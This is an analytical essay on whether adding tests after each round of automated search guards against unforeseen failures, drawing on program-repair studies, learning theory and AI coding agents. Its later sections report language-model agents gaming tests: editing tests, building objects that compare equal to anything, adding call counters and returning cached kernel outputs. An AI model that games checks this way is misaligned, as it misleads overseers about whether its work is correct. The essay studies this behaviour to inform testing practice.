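# Whether expanding test suites can guard optimised systems against failures that no one anticipated

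## The question, the terms and the argument in four steps

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking what it does. Many programs, engineering designs and AI models now come from an automatic search, in which a computer proposes candidates, scores each one and keeps whatever scores higher. Evolutionary algorithms work this way, and training a neural network is a broadly similar search. *AICHILLES* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that rewrite scheduling code, which is scored on a fixed set of workloads.

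No set of tests covers every situation the finished system will meet, so its makers usually work in rounds. They run the search, try out the winning candidate, write a new test for each failure they find, and search again. After some rounds, the winner passes all the tests. One argument holds that this protects only weakly against failures nobody anticipated, because the search can choose among an enormous range of candidates while the tests cover a few cases, and some failures are of a kind nobody thought to test for.

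### A search for the fastest sorting program

Suppose a company wants the fastest possible program for sorting lists of numbers. Its engineers set up a search that starts from a plain sorting program and repeatedly changes it, keeping each change that makes it faster. A program that does nothing would be faster still, so they also require each version to sort twenty test lists of five to ten numbers correctly. By morning the search has found a program that sorts all twenty correctly in a small fraction of the original time.

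Then somebody types in 3, 1, 2 and gets 3, 1, 2 back. The winner looks up answers instead of sorting. It has a table of the twenty test lists and their sorted versions, finds the right row from the first two numbers, and outputs the sorted version. It returns any other list unchanged.

A table with twenty-one rows would still pass if the engineers added 3, 1, 2 as a twenty-first list, so they instead add a list of five to ten numbers that a random generator draws anew each time the search scores a candidate. No table of reasonable size can hold every possible list. The search runs again, and its next winner does sort, using a fixed sequence of comparisons that handles at most ten numbers and avoids the bookkeeping that longer lists require. Given eleven numbers, it sorts the first ten and leaves the last where it was.

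Each test list, together with the rule for judging the answer, is a *test case*. Strictly, the random list is a new test case at every scoring. A *test suite* is a finite set of test cases that a system must pass or is scored on. The *oracle* is the rule or reference used to judge whether a behaviour is correct; here it could be a slow but trusted sorting program. In the notation of *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the oracle O(d, S(d)) returns pass or fail for a system S and an input d, and a suite is a subset of the inputs that S accepts.

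The input to a test is usually easy to supply. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) explains that the oracle is the hard part, because it has to get the right answer from somewhere. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues compare real oracles with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that is always right but that nobody can know except in trivial cases. They call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct by the ground truth, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An incomplete oracle produces false alarms, and an unsound one produces what *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls a miss, where the program passes although it did something wrong.

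Tests can easily miss a requirement. A correctly sorted list has its numbers in order and contains the same numbers as the original. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes researchers who used GenProg, a system that repairs programs by simulated evolution, to fix a faulty sorting program, but checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the check because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

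An oracle does not have to be a full specification. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) requires only that it determine whether a given test should pass on a given version of the program. The paper also notes that engineers may have different oracles. For example, if the company sorts customer records by date, one engineer may expect records with the same date to keep their original order, while another may not care.

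An *optimiser* is any process that proposes candidates and keeps those that score higher, whether it is evolution, training, an AI agent or a team of people. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studies something close to the simplest possible version. The loop holds one current best program, c. Each round, a language model proposes one revision, c′, which replaces c if and only if S(c′) > S(c), where S is the score. Anything the engineers want but have not included in S has no effect on this comparison.

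The *test-and-fix loop* wraps a second loop around this one: optimise, find a failure, add a test for it, optimise again. *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) uses a careful form of it to improve AI agents that carry out tasks on files and databases. It freezes the evaluator, the program that scores the agent's work, during each search. Between searches, it takes a result that the evaluator wrongly accepted and compares it with a stronger model's result on the same task. It then uses a difference between them to build a pair of new test cases, one with the fault and one without. A revised evaluator replaces the old one only if it judges the new cases correctly and preserves every earlier verdict. The search then starts again.

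Someone or something outside the suite has to detect that a passing result is wrong. Li and colleagues use a separate checker that is hidden from the search. In the sorting example, the person who typed in 3, 1, 2 detected the error. That list is a *counterexample*, an input on which a candidate that passed the suite fails. The table program is also a pure case of *overfitting to the tests*, since it does better on the tests than on the inputs they are meant to represent. A *held-out test* is one whose content and results are hidden from the optimiser during the search. If the engineers had held back a few lists and tried them on the winning program, they would have caught the problem without relying on someone to try a new list out of curiosity.

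### Two spaces

The *input space* is all the situations that the finished system could meet. For a sorting program, these include the lists it might be given, but Barr and colleagues also count platform settings, database contents, the state of attached devices and memory limits among the things that can change a program's behaviour. The *search space* is all the candidate systems and settings that the optimiser could produce. Some writers call it the configuration space, which can be confusing because Gallego uses "configuration" for a *test setting*, the run-time parameters under which someone tests a program. Test settings are part of the input space.

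Tests sample the input space, and the optimiser moves through the search space. Both are very large even in the toy example. The numbers from 1 to 10 have 3,628,800 possible orders, so twenty test lists would cover about one in 181,000 of them, and the input space also includes every other list. There are about 10 to the power 340 possible programs that are 200 characters long and use a set of 50 symbols. Most do not run, but those that do include good sorting programs, lookup tables and programs that sort ten numbers and stop.

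A new test case checks one more point in the input space. In the search space, it removes every candidate that fails at that point, which can be a great many. The random list, for example, removed all the lookup tables at once. Let P(T) be the set of candidates that pass every test in a suite T, and R the set of candidates that behave correctly on the entire input space. If the oracle never raises a false alarm, R lies inside P(T) for every suite, and adding tests can only shrink P(T) towards R. The argument concerns the faulty candidates in P(T) and how readily an optimiser ends up with one of them.

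### The argument

1. Many systems pass any finite suite, and some of them are faulty.
2. A search tends to pick faulty ones wherever the fault raises the score.
3. Adding the failure just found removes that fault but leaves others for the next round.
4. Some failures cannot appear in the suite, because nobody thought of the input or of the check.

If all four steps hold, the system that the search selects may pass a long and growing test suite and still have kinds of fault that nobody looked for, and the search will have made this more likely.

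A short construction supports premise 1. A correct sorting program will still pass its test suite if someone adds a line that returns a wrong answer for a single list outside the suite. This holds for twenty tests or twenty million, as long as one possible input remains untested and the altered program is in the search space. The result alone is not very alarming, because a programmer has no reason to write that line.

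The reason is in premise 2. Leaving out work saves time, so a program that skips long lists runs faster than a correct one, and the search keeps it. This can happen without any intent to cheat. The premise doesn't cover faults that slow the program down, which the search will tend to remove. Lehman and colleagues add that a loophole in the score is often easier for evolution to reach than the behaviour the experimenter intended, so a search may find the loophole first even where a correct solution would score as well.

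The published arguments closest to premise 3 come from writing about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes a designer who sees an AI do something undesirable and adds a penalty for it. The system then settles on the most similar behaviour that escapes the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the forbidden behaviour probably scored highly, so similar behaviours are likely to score well too. In the sorting example, a program that skips work on unseen lists is replaced by one that skips work on long lists. After the engineers add long lists to the tests, the next winner might drop repeated numbers, if no test list contains any.

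*Nearest unblocked strategy* gives three conditions for this problem to arise. A search must be able to find substitutes for what the designer has blocked. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the substitutes, which rules out noughts and crosses, where a designer can go through every square. And the designer must lack an exact criterion of success. Chess does not meet this last condition. It is too complicated for people to identify every winning move, but the rules define checkmate, so a chess program doesn't need endless patches about which positions count as wins. Sorting falls in between, because an exact check exists for any single list but the engineers have no way to apply it to all lists.

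A test case is also narrower than a penalty, because it covers one input rather than a described class of behaviour, and it may or may not force a repair that works on other inputs. Arbital's *Patch resistance* discusses problems that reappear elsewhere after a simple fix, and says they are not necessarily unsolvable. It distinguishes domains with a common core, where competence in one part brings competence in others, from domains where each part needs its own correction. Premise 3 is strong to the extent that an optimised system's faults resemble the second kind of domain, with each fault needing its own test.

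Premise 4 is about what the designers had in mind. Another Arbital entry, *Unforeseen maximum*, contrasts the options a programmer thinks of with those the AI will consider. The programmer picks a goal because the best option they thought of looks good, but a bad option they didn't think of scores higher. Similarly, an *unanticipated failure* is one whose triggering situation, harmful behaviour or route nobody had considered when the tests were designed.

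Suppose the company's lists sometimes contain a blank where a number should be, and the program crashes on blanks. If nobody thought of blanks, nobody wrote a test with one. Now suppose the program instead saves a copy of every list in a file that other users of the machine can read. It does this on every test run, and every test passes because no oracle checks files. The word "cannot" in premise 4 fits the file better than the blank, because a random generator can produce an input that nobody imagined, but a test suite has only the checks it is given.

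### What "guard against" can mean

Whether a growing test suite guards against unanticipated failures depends on what "guard" means. In the strictest sense, it means to *rule out* a failure. Let F be the set of inputs on which the finished program behaves wrongly. Ruling out all failures means showing that F is empty, while for one kind of failure it is enough to show that no input in F triggers it.

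A weaker aim is to *bound the rate* of failure by showing that inputs from F come up in use with a probability below some small number. That probability depends on who uses the program and for what. ASTQB's *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3* uses the term "operational profile" for a description of the tasks that a system performs and their probabilities. The program that handles at most ten numbers fails on almost every list that could exist. If only one in 10,000 of the company's lists is longer than that, the program's failure rate there is at most one in 10,000, but it would be useless to a firm that sorts only long lists.

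Or people may settle for *noticing a failure in time*. After each sort, the company could check that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, and re-sort the list with the slow trusted program whenever the check fails. The fast program would still make mistakes, but they would cause only a short delay. But a warning about the readable file would come too late if a stranger had already copied the data.

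The answer may differ for each meaning. Ruling out a failure requires an argument that covers inputs no one has tried. Bounding the failure rate does not require anyone to have anticipated the failure, if the oracle recognises it when it occurs and the tests resemble actual use. Noticing a failure in time requires a check that runs while the system is at work, and harm that is slow or reversible enough for someone to step in.

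## What passing a finite test suite shows, before and after a search

According to premise 1, many systems pass any finite test suite. A small example shows how many, and why the number alone settles little.

### Counting the systems that pass

Suppose a program reads ten bits and answers yes or no. It has 2^10, or 1,024, possible inputs. A candidate function assigns an answer to each input, so there are 2^1024 candidates, a number with 309 digits. Each test of a new input eliminates the half of the remaining candidates that answer it wrongly. After 100 tests, 2^924 candidates remain. After 200, 2^824 remain, and only one of them is correct on every input.

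On any untested input, half of the surviving functions return yes and half return no. After 100 tests, a survivor picked at random will be wrong, on average, on about 462 of the other 924 inputs. After 200 tests, the figure is about 412 out of 824. In both cases the expected error rate on untested inputs is one half, the same as for a function picked with no tests at all. If every possible function is a candidate and all are equally likely, tests give information only about the inputs they cover.

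Polynomials behave very differently. If a system is known to compute a polynomial of degree at most d, its values at d + 1 different points fix it completely. Two tests are enough for a straight line (d = 1), and they reveal its value at infinitely many other points. But the result depends on the assumption about the degree. If p(x) gives the right values at the points x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, where n = d + 1, then so does

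p(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ)

for any number c, because the added term is zero at every tested point. This second polynomial has a degree only one higher than the assumption allows, and a large c makes it as wrong as anyone likes between the points.

An assumption can also make a few tests sufficient for the ten-bit program. If the bits are read as a number from 0 to 1,023, and every candidate program answers "no" below some threshold and "yes" from there upwards, then a "no" at 611 and a "yes" at 612 settle all 1,024 answers. Tests identify a system only within an assumed class of systems, so any conclusion about untested inputs depends partly on that assumption.

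### What testers assume about programmers

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The ten-bit program is an exception because someone could test all 1,024 inputs. Few real programs have so few possible inputs.

In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart set out conditions under which passing a test suite would establish that a program is correct. The conditions apply to the rule used to choose the suite. A rule is *reliable* for a program if the program passes either all the suites that satisfy the rule or none of them. A rule is *valid* if, whenever the program has a fault, at least one of those suites reveals it. If a rule is both, passing a single suite is enough, because a fault would make the program fail at least one suite and therefore all of them.

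The sorting program that handles at most ten numbers shows how either property can be missing. It passes every suite that fits the rule "any twenty lists of five to ten numbers", so that rule is reliable for it but not valid. The rule "any twenty lists of any length" is valid but not reliable, because only some of its suites contain a long list that the program gets wrong. To know that a rule has both properties, a tester needs to know a good deal about the faults the program might have. Both properties also depend on the program as well as the rule, so they may not carry over when a search replaces the program.

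In 1978, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward proposed a more practical assumption for testers, the *competent programmer hypothesis*, which holds that programmers write programs that are close to correct. A tester then mainly needs to distinguish the program from similar ones, such as a version with "less than" in place of "at most", or one with a loop that stops a step early. They also proposed a "coupling effect", by which tests sensitive enough to catch simple faults tend to catch complicated ones too. Mutation testing builds on both ideas. A tool plants small faults in a program and counts how many the suite detects. In the counting example, the hypothesis shrinks the class from all possible programs to those close to the correct one.

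The hypothesis is about how programs are made. A programmer asked to sort a list tries to sort it and makes mistakes along the way. An automated search is guided only by a score, so only the score can keep the winning program close to a correct one. The lookup table from the sorting example has almost nothing in common with a correct sorting program.

### Repair programs that deleted the problem

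Automated program repair gave this an early trial. Tools such as GenProg start from a program that fails at least one test and try out changes until the whole suite passes. GenProg's makers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in real software. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, went back to the patches and found a correct one for only 2 of the 105. (They also found that 36 of the 105 were deliberate changes to the software and not bugs, but 2 is still a small number.)

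For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the reported patches gave the right output on the test inputs. Some of the test scripts checked only whether the program exited with code 0, which usually means it finished without an error, so a wrong answer could count as a pass. Of the 110 patches that gave the right outputs, 104 amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. If a test fails because a piece of code misbehaves, removing that code may be the easiest way to pass. The deletions removed wanted features, and some patches introduced new security vulnerabilities.

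Qi and colleagues built Kali, a repair tool that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects, compared with GenProg's 18, and correct patches for 3, compared with GenProg's 2.

For many of the incorrect patches, the suite already contained an input that exposed the fault, but the oracle's check of the result was too weak to catch it. Qi and colleagues then corrected the scripts, added fault-exposing tests for all the incorrect patches, and ran GenProg again, but it produced no patches. The better tests had removed the bad patches without leading the search to good ones. One possible reason is that GenProg could build very few correct patches for these defects. A later tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the defects, but only 3 of those patches were in GenProg's. Another possible reason is that most of the defects had only one failing test, so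 the score showed no progress until a patch passed every test.

Qi and colleagues concluded that a test suite that works for human developers may not work for an automatic patch generator, which has less context. One would expect this if the developers' suites had relied on the competent programmer hypothesis all along.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also from 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the same problem with independent tests. They collected 998 faulty student versions of six small programs from a first programming course. Each program had two test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the assignment and one that a tool generated, with some manual help, to exercise every branch of a model solution. They had GenProg and a similar tool build patches using one suite, then tested the patches on the other. The patches often broke behaviour that the first suite had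 tested only lightly. For programs that already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break passing tests as to fix failing ones.

The students also overfitted, and the tools did no worse, which makes the contrast between people and machines less clear. The students could submit as often as they liked, and each time they learned only how many tests they had passed. This resembles a search against a score, so the competent programmer hypothesis may depend on working conditions as well as on who is programming.

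Both studies looked at tools that generate patches and test them. Other tools use the tests to derive logical constraints on what a piece of code should compute, then construct code that satisfies them. Le, Thung and colleagues found in 2018 that these tools also overfit. In an experiment on 224 bugs, *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) found that adding automatically generated tests could change which patch a tool produced but wasn't effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones.

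### What code coverage adds

A common measure of a suite's thoroughness is *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. Low coverage is a useful warning, because an untested line could do anything, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that a program is correct. The sorting program that stops at ten numbers has no code for longer lists, so tests on short lists can run every line. The same is true of the lookup table if the tests use every row. A search can also raise coverage by deleting code the tests don't run.

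In *Moving the Goalposts*, a 2014 paper on automatic test generation, Gay, Staats and colleagues reported that suites a tool had generated to reach high coverage found about as many faults as random suites of the same size, and often fewer. The tools tended to take the shortest path to each uncovered piece of code and leave most other inputs at their default values. Many of these tests ran the faulty code, but the wrong value never reached an output that the oracle checked, an effect known as masking.

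Coverage worked better as a supplement. When the researchers cut random suites down to subsets that kept the same coverage, those subsets found up to 135% more faults than suites a tool had built for coverage. A stricter measure, which requires the effect of each tested condition to reach something the oracle monitors, also helped. Suites built to satisfy it detected up to 26% more faults in avionics software than random suites of equal size. Smith and colleagues likewise found that suites with higher coverage led to better patches. Coverage helps mainly by pointing to code the tests haven't run, but it can't reveal that necessary code is missing.

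### How many random tests are enough

If the tests are drawn at random from the situations in which the program will be used, they support a statement about its failure rate without any assumption about the programmer. Suppose the program is fixed in advance and fails on a fraction ε of its uses. The chance that it passes N independent random tests is (1 − ε)^N, which is just under 5% for ε = 1/1,000 and N = 3,000. The chance is even lower if the program fails more often. In this sense, passing all 3,000 tests shows a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

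This calculation does not depend on the size of the input space, so it is a good answer to the complaint that tests cover only a few cases. But it holds only if someone chose the program before seeing the test results. If a search tries 1,000 programs that each fail once in 1,000 uses, on average about 50 of them will pass all 3,000 tests by luck, and the search will return one of these. If it could choose among 2^100 programs that each fail once in 100 uses, about 10^17 would pass.

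A guarantee that survives the search has to cover every candidate the search might return. Let H be the class of candidates and |H| their number. A candidate with a failure rate of ε or more passes N tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is no more than e^(−εN). The probability that *any* such candidate passes is at most the sum of these probabilities, |H| × e^(−εN). If this should be no more than some small number δ, then it suffices to run

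N = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate in H that passes all of them then has a failure rate below ε. This includes the one that the optimiser picks, even if it has seen the tests and used them for many rounds, as long as H was fixed before anyone drew the tests.

For a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the formula gives these numbers:

| What the search can choose from | Sufficient number of random tests |
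|---|---|
| One program, fixed in advance | about 3,000 |
| 2^100 candidates | about 72,300 |
| All texts of 200 characters from 50 symbols | about 785,000 |
| All programs of 8,000 bits | about 5.5 million |

The sufficient number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Each doubling of the search space adds about 693 tests, and going from one candidate to 2^100 multiplies the sufficient number by only 24. Comparing a few tests with a huge number of candidates therefore makes premise 1 look stronger than it is.

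A program short enough to specify in 100 bits can't memorise the answers to tens of thousands of unrelated tests. It has to follow some rule that fits them all, and a rule that often fails in use would probably have failed on one of them. The class of functions on ten bits, however, has a candidate for every possible list of 1,024 answers. For a failure rate below 10%, the formula gives about 7,100 random tests for that class, about seven times the number of inputs, so it would be easier to test every input.

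Large neural networks look nearly as hopeless by this standard. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters would need some 11 trillion tests. Yet networks this large, trained on far fewer examples, often do well on new data of the same kind. The formula gives a number of tests that is sufficient in the worst case, but fewer may be enough. It allows for an optimiser that returns the worst candidate that passes, and one objection is that real optimisers favour simple solutions.

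One version of the formula gives the objection some support. It uses a code for writing down candidates, fixed in advance, in which no candidate's description is the beginning of another's. If the winning candidate's description is L bits long, then (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε tests suffice, however many longer candidates the search could have returned. A winner with a 100-bit description needs only about 72,300 tests, even if the search could also have returned 8,000-bit programs.

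This is a strong reply to the worry about memorising, but it does less about faults that make a program *simpler*. Returning an empty list is simpler than sorting, and deleting a function is simpler than repairing it. GenProg trims its patches to the smallest version that still passes, but Smith and colleagues found that this did not reduce overfitting. These faults are consistent with the formula, whose ε counts only failures that the oracle detects, in situations like those the tests are drawn from. A program that returns an empty list can pass 72,300 tests if the oracle checks only for numbers out of order. If the test lists never have more than ten numbers, the guarantee covers only lists that short.

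### What the score leaves out

Luck is only part of the effect of selection, because a search does not choose evenly among the candidates that pass. Suppose 1 in 10,000 passing candidates has a fault that also makes it faster than every correct one. Someone who picks a passing candidate at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting such a fault. Someone who draws 10,000 passing candidates at random and keeps the fastest has a 63% chance, and with 50,000 draws the chance is over 99%. Premise 2 therefore holds for faults of this kind, and a stronger search is more likely to select a candidate that has one.

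*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of this. The world's state has L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. The attributes share limited resources, expressed as the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person gives a machine a score that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L), and the machine changes the world step by step until the score is as high as it can go.

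Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every attribute outside the score ends up at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still above its minimum, the machine could raise the score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one that the score includes, so the process would not have converged.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The person cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. No value can go below zero, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16, and the system's score includes only revenue and engagement. The system might first move all four values to 5, which raises utility to 20, the highest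 possible. But the score can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Utility is then about 14, lower than at the start. An observer who looked only at the first half of the run would have thought the score was working well.

The first theorem does not show that the final state is bad, since the lowest possible value of an attribute might be quite acceptable. The second theorem gives the conditions for real damage. Take any level of utility, however low. The machine is sure to end up at or below it if two things hold:

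- For any chosen level of utility, the set of possible states that reach it is closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one attribute outside the score can fall far enough.

The first condition holds, for example, when each attribute has diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, and two technical conditions hold, then trading unscored attributes for scored ones eventually lowers utility.

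The model fits the sorting program that stops at ten numbers, where the unscored attribute is correctness on long lists. It fits less well where an unscored attribute uses none of the shared resource, because it assumes that every attribute uses some. It also assumes that the search runs to the end, and many real searches stop long before that.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the person change the score at regular intervals, much like the test-and-fix loop. If the machine can be arbitrarily wasteful, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once, because it might destroy a great deal of something unscored for a tiny gain in the score. They therefore assume that the machine is *efficient*, meaning that it gives up unscored attributes only as far as this raises the score. If the person then always scores the J most sensitive attributes, and the machine moves slowly enough between changes,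 utility rises with every round until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

This is an argument for updating the score and against a pessimistic reading of the loop. But it requires the person to know how much every attribute matters at each point, including attributes outside the score, and nobody knows this about an attribute that nobody has thought of.

### AI agents that write code to pass tests

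Language models learn from code that people wrote, which might keep their programs close to what a competent programmer would produce. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested whether models keep to a task's description when the tests contradict it. They altered the tests for programming tasks from two existing collections, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected answer to a wrong one. In the "conflicting" version, they added a copy of a test with a different expected answer, so that the suite contradicted itself. They instructed the models to follow the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. No program can both meet the description and pass the tests, so every pass counts as an exploit.

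GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench, which involve changes to real software projects, and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, which are self-contained puzzles. Models often just edited the tests, but some wrote code that no one designing a test suite for human programmers would anticipate. When a test required the same value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrapped the value in a new type of object that counted as equal to any string. In another task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter so that a function returned a different value the second time a test called it.

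The results varied a good deal with the set-up:

- *Instructions.* On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate of exploits fell from 92% to 1% between looser and stricter wording. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the difference was only between 66% and 54%.
- *Feedback.* Letting models see failed tests and try again raised the average rate of exploits on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. It also raised honest success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.
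- *A way out.* When models could flag a task for a person and stop, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

Stronger models generally exploited the tests more, although the newer Claude models did so less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. All eight models are from 2025, so the exact rates are out of date. The rates also don't estimate how often a pass on an ordinary task is an exploit, because these tasks could be passed only by exploiting the tests. The results do show that an agent can pass a suite while violating a description it was given, and that the wording of the task can matter as much as the tests.

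A study of GPU kernels has no such artificial contradiction. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, and AI developers want kernels to run as fast as possible. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 40 attempts at each of 59 problems. A test compared each kernel's output with that of a reference program, and the agents tried to make the kernels that passed run faster. This is close to the sorting company's search, with a language model proposing the changes.

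The researchers wanted to catch kernels that skipped work, but they could not list every way of doing so in advance, so they calculated a "speed of light" for each problem, a lower limit on its running time. This limit is the larger of the time the hardware needs to do the arithmetic at full speed and the time it needs to move the data. A kernel that beats the limit by more than 10% has probably left something out. Few did, because most kernels that skipped work were still too slow. A language model that reviewed the code, using the speed-of-light report as a guide to what a proper kernel should do, caught many more.

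Some kernels ignored their input and returned a stored answer. Others calculated only part of the result and filled in the rest with zeros, or replaced a complicated function with a straight line that fitted the test inputs. The reviewer flagged stored or constant outputs 104 to 139 times in each version of the agent with GPT-5.2, the strongest model, but such outputs were rare with the weaker models. Hari and colleagues think that this trick takes a level of reasoning that the weaker models lack. Skipped steps turned up in all three models.

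With one version of the agent, GPT-5.2's kernels appeared to run 5.34 times as fast as the standard library, but only 2.85 times as fast once the researchers removed the suspect ones. In the same set-up, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 2.28 to 1.27 when they removed solutions that only called existing library functions. Those solutions were valid programs but not the new kernels the researchers wanted. A language model assigned the labels and may have made mistakes, and three models from one company are a small sample. Still, the pattern agrees with premise 2, that a model able to find more ways to raise the score also finds more of the wrong ones.

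The reviewer also noted smaller faults that the researchers decided to accept. Some kernels worked only if their data was contiguous in memory, as it always was in the tests. Others stored a copy of the network's weights and would have kept using the old values after an update. These faults made little difference to the measured speed and could get through simply because no test checked for them, so they are examples of premise 1 without premise 2.

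Once an agent had found a shortcut, its later attempts tended to keep it. Instructions against gaming did not reliably help. With GPT-5-mini, they reduced the number of flagged attempts in two versions of the agent but increased it in the other two, in one case from 50 to 95. Agents that had to analyse the problem, rank their ideas and test them in separate stages gamed the tests much less.

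## What adding tests after each round achieves

Engineers who catch a program returning stored answers can add a test that it fails and run the search again. Under Premise 3, this removes the fault they caught but leaves others for the next round. How much that matters depends on how many rounds are needed. Computer scientists worked out much of the relevant theory in the 1980s for a slightly different problem.

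### The loop as an algorithm

Let H be the set of candidates that the search can produce, S the score and T the test suite, which may start out empty. The test-and-fix loop then has three steps:

1. The optimiser proposes the candidate c that has the highest score S among those in H that pass every test in T.
2. A *finder* (a person, a program or ordinary use) looks for an input on which c behaves wrongly.
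3. If the finder reports such an input, the engineers add it to T with the right answer and go back to step 1. Otherwise they stop and keep c.

If H is finite and contains a correct program, the oracle is never wrong, and the finder never misses a counterexample when one exists, then the loop must end with a correct program. Every counterexample removes at least the candidate that failed on it, so there can be at most |H| − 1 counterexamples. Each one is also a new input, because c had already passed all the tests in T, so there can't be more counterexamples than inputs. These limits offer little practical assurance when |H| and the number of inputs are both astronomically large.

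In 1988 Dana Angluin analysed learners that identify an unknown rule by asking questions. In one kind of question, the *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a rule, and a teacher either confirms it or gives an input on which it is wrong. This is the same loop, with the optimiser as the learner and the finder as the teacher. The learner can do much better than trying the rules one by one if it proposes a majority vote, which answers each input the way most of the remaining rules do. Each error the teacher finds then eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, because they made the same error. For a class H of candidate rules, this takes at most log₂|H| counterexamples, or 100 if the class has 2^100 candidates.

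Nick Littlestone, also in 1988, studied a learner that sees inputs one at a time, predicts the answer to each and then learns the correct answer. He looked for *mistake bounds*, which limit the number of wrong predictions for any sequence of inputs. A learner that makes at most M mistakes also needs at most M counterexamples in Angluin's setting, since it can propose its current prediction rule and treat each counterexample as a mistake. Littlestone also showed how to work out the best bound for any class of rules.

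These learners choose their proposals in order to learn quickly. An optimiser proposes whatever scores highest, which can be a terrible way to learn.

### A thousand programs with one fault each

Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs and 1,001 candidate programs. One program is correct. Each of the others is wrong on exactly one input, different for each program, and saves a little time by skipping the work there. The optimiser proposes the fastest program that passes the tests.

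The first proposal fails on, say, input 412. The engineers add that test, and the second proposal passes it but fails on input 87. Each new test removes exactly one candidate, so the process selects the correct program only after 1,000 rounds. By then the suite contains every possible input, which the engineers could have tested at the start.

After 999 rounds, the winner still gets one input in 1,000 wrong, exactly like the first winner. The suite has grown from nothing to 999 tests without any effect on the share of inputs that fail. (The engineers do gain something if a few inputs are much more common than the rest and they happen to find those first.)

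A learner that proposed the majority vote of the same 1,001 candidates would be right the first time, because on every input 1,000 of them agree with the correct program. If one of the other candidates had been the right one, a single counterexample would have identified it. The process takes 1,000 rounds only because the score ranks every faulty program above the correct one.

### A threshold

Suppose a program has to decide which orders need a manager's approval. Orders are whole-dollar amounts from $0 to $999, and the manager wants to see every order at or above a certain threshold. Nobody has written the threshold down, but she can say whether she wants to see a given order. The candidate thresholds range from $0, where she sees every order, to $1,000, where she sees none.

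An optimiser that always proposes the middle remaining threshold, starting with 500, can rule out at least half of the candidates after each mistake. If the program let through an order that the manager wanted to see, the right threshold is below 500. If it sent her an order she didn't want to see, the right threshold is above 500. The number of candidates falls from 1,001 to at most 500, 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and then 1, so the tenth proposal at the latest is right.

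But if the score rewards saving the manager's time, the optimiser starts with 1,000. Suppose she wants to see every order. If she first complains about a $999 order, the optimiser next proposes 999. If she then complains about a $998 order, it proposes 998, and at this rate the loop can take 1,000 rounds.

This loop would need far fewer complaints if the counterexamples were better chosen. If the first complaint is about an order of $0, that one test rules out every wrong threshold. If each complaint is instead about an order chosen at random from those the program got wrong, the loop needs only about 7.5 complaints on average. Choosing better counterexamples can't help with the thousand faulty programs, because each has only one failure to find.

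The sorting program that stops at ten numbers is more like the threshold. If the engineers add a list of eleven numbers, the next winner may stop at eleven. A list of 1,000 numbers would remove that program and any other that stops before 1,000. So when engineers find a failure, it helps to look for its most extreme version before writing the test.

The table shows how many counterexamples each approach needs in the worst case, including for the class of all yes-or-no functions on ten bits.

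| Candidates | Size of the class | Best learner | Highest score first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fault each | 1,001 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Thresholds | 1,001 | 9 | 1,000 |
| All functions on ten bits | 2^1024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The first two classes are the same size, so size can't explain the difference between them. How well the loop works depends on how many other faults one failure exposes and which of the remaining candidates the optimiser selects. Premise 3 is right about a search in which each failure exposes only one fault and faulty programs tend to score higher. It is much too pessimistic if one test can remove a whole family of faults.

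### When the finder misses something

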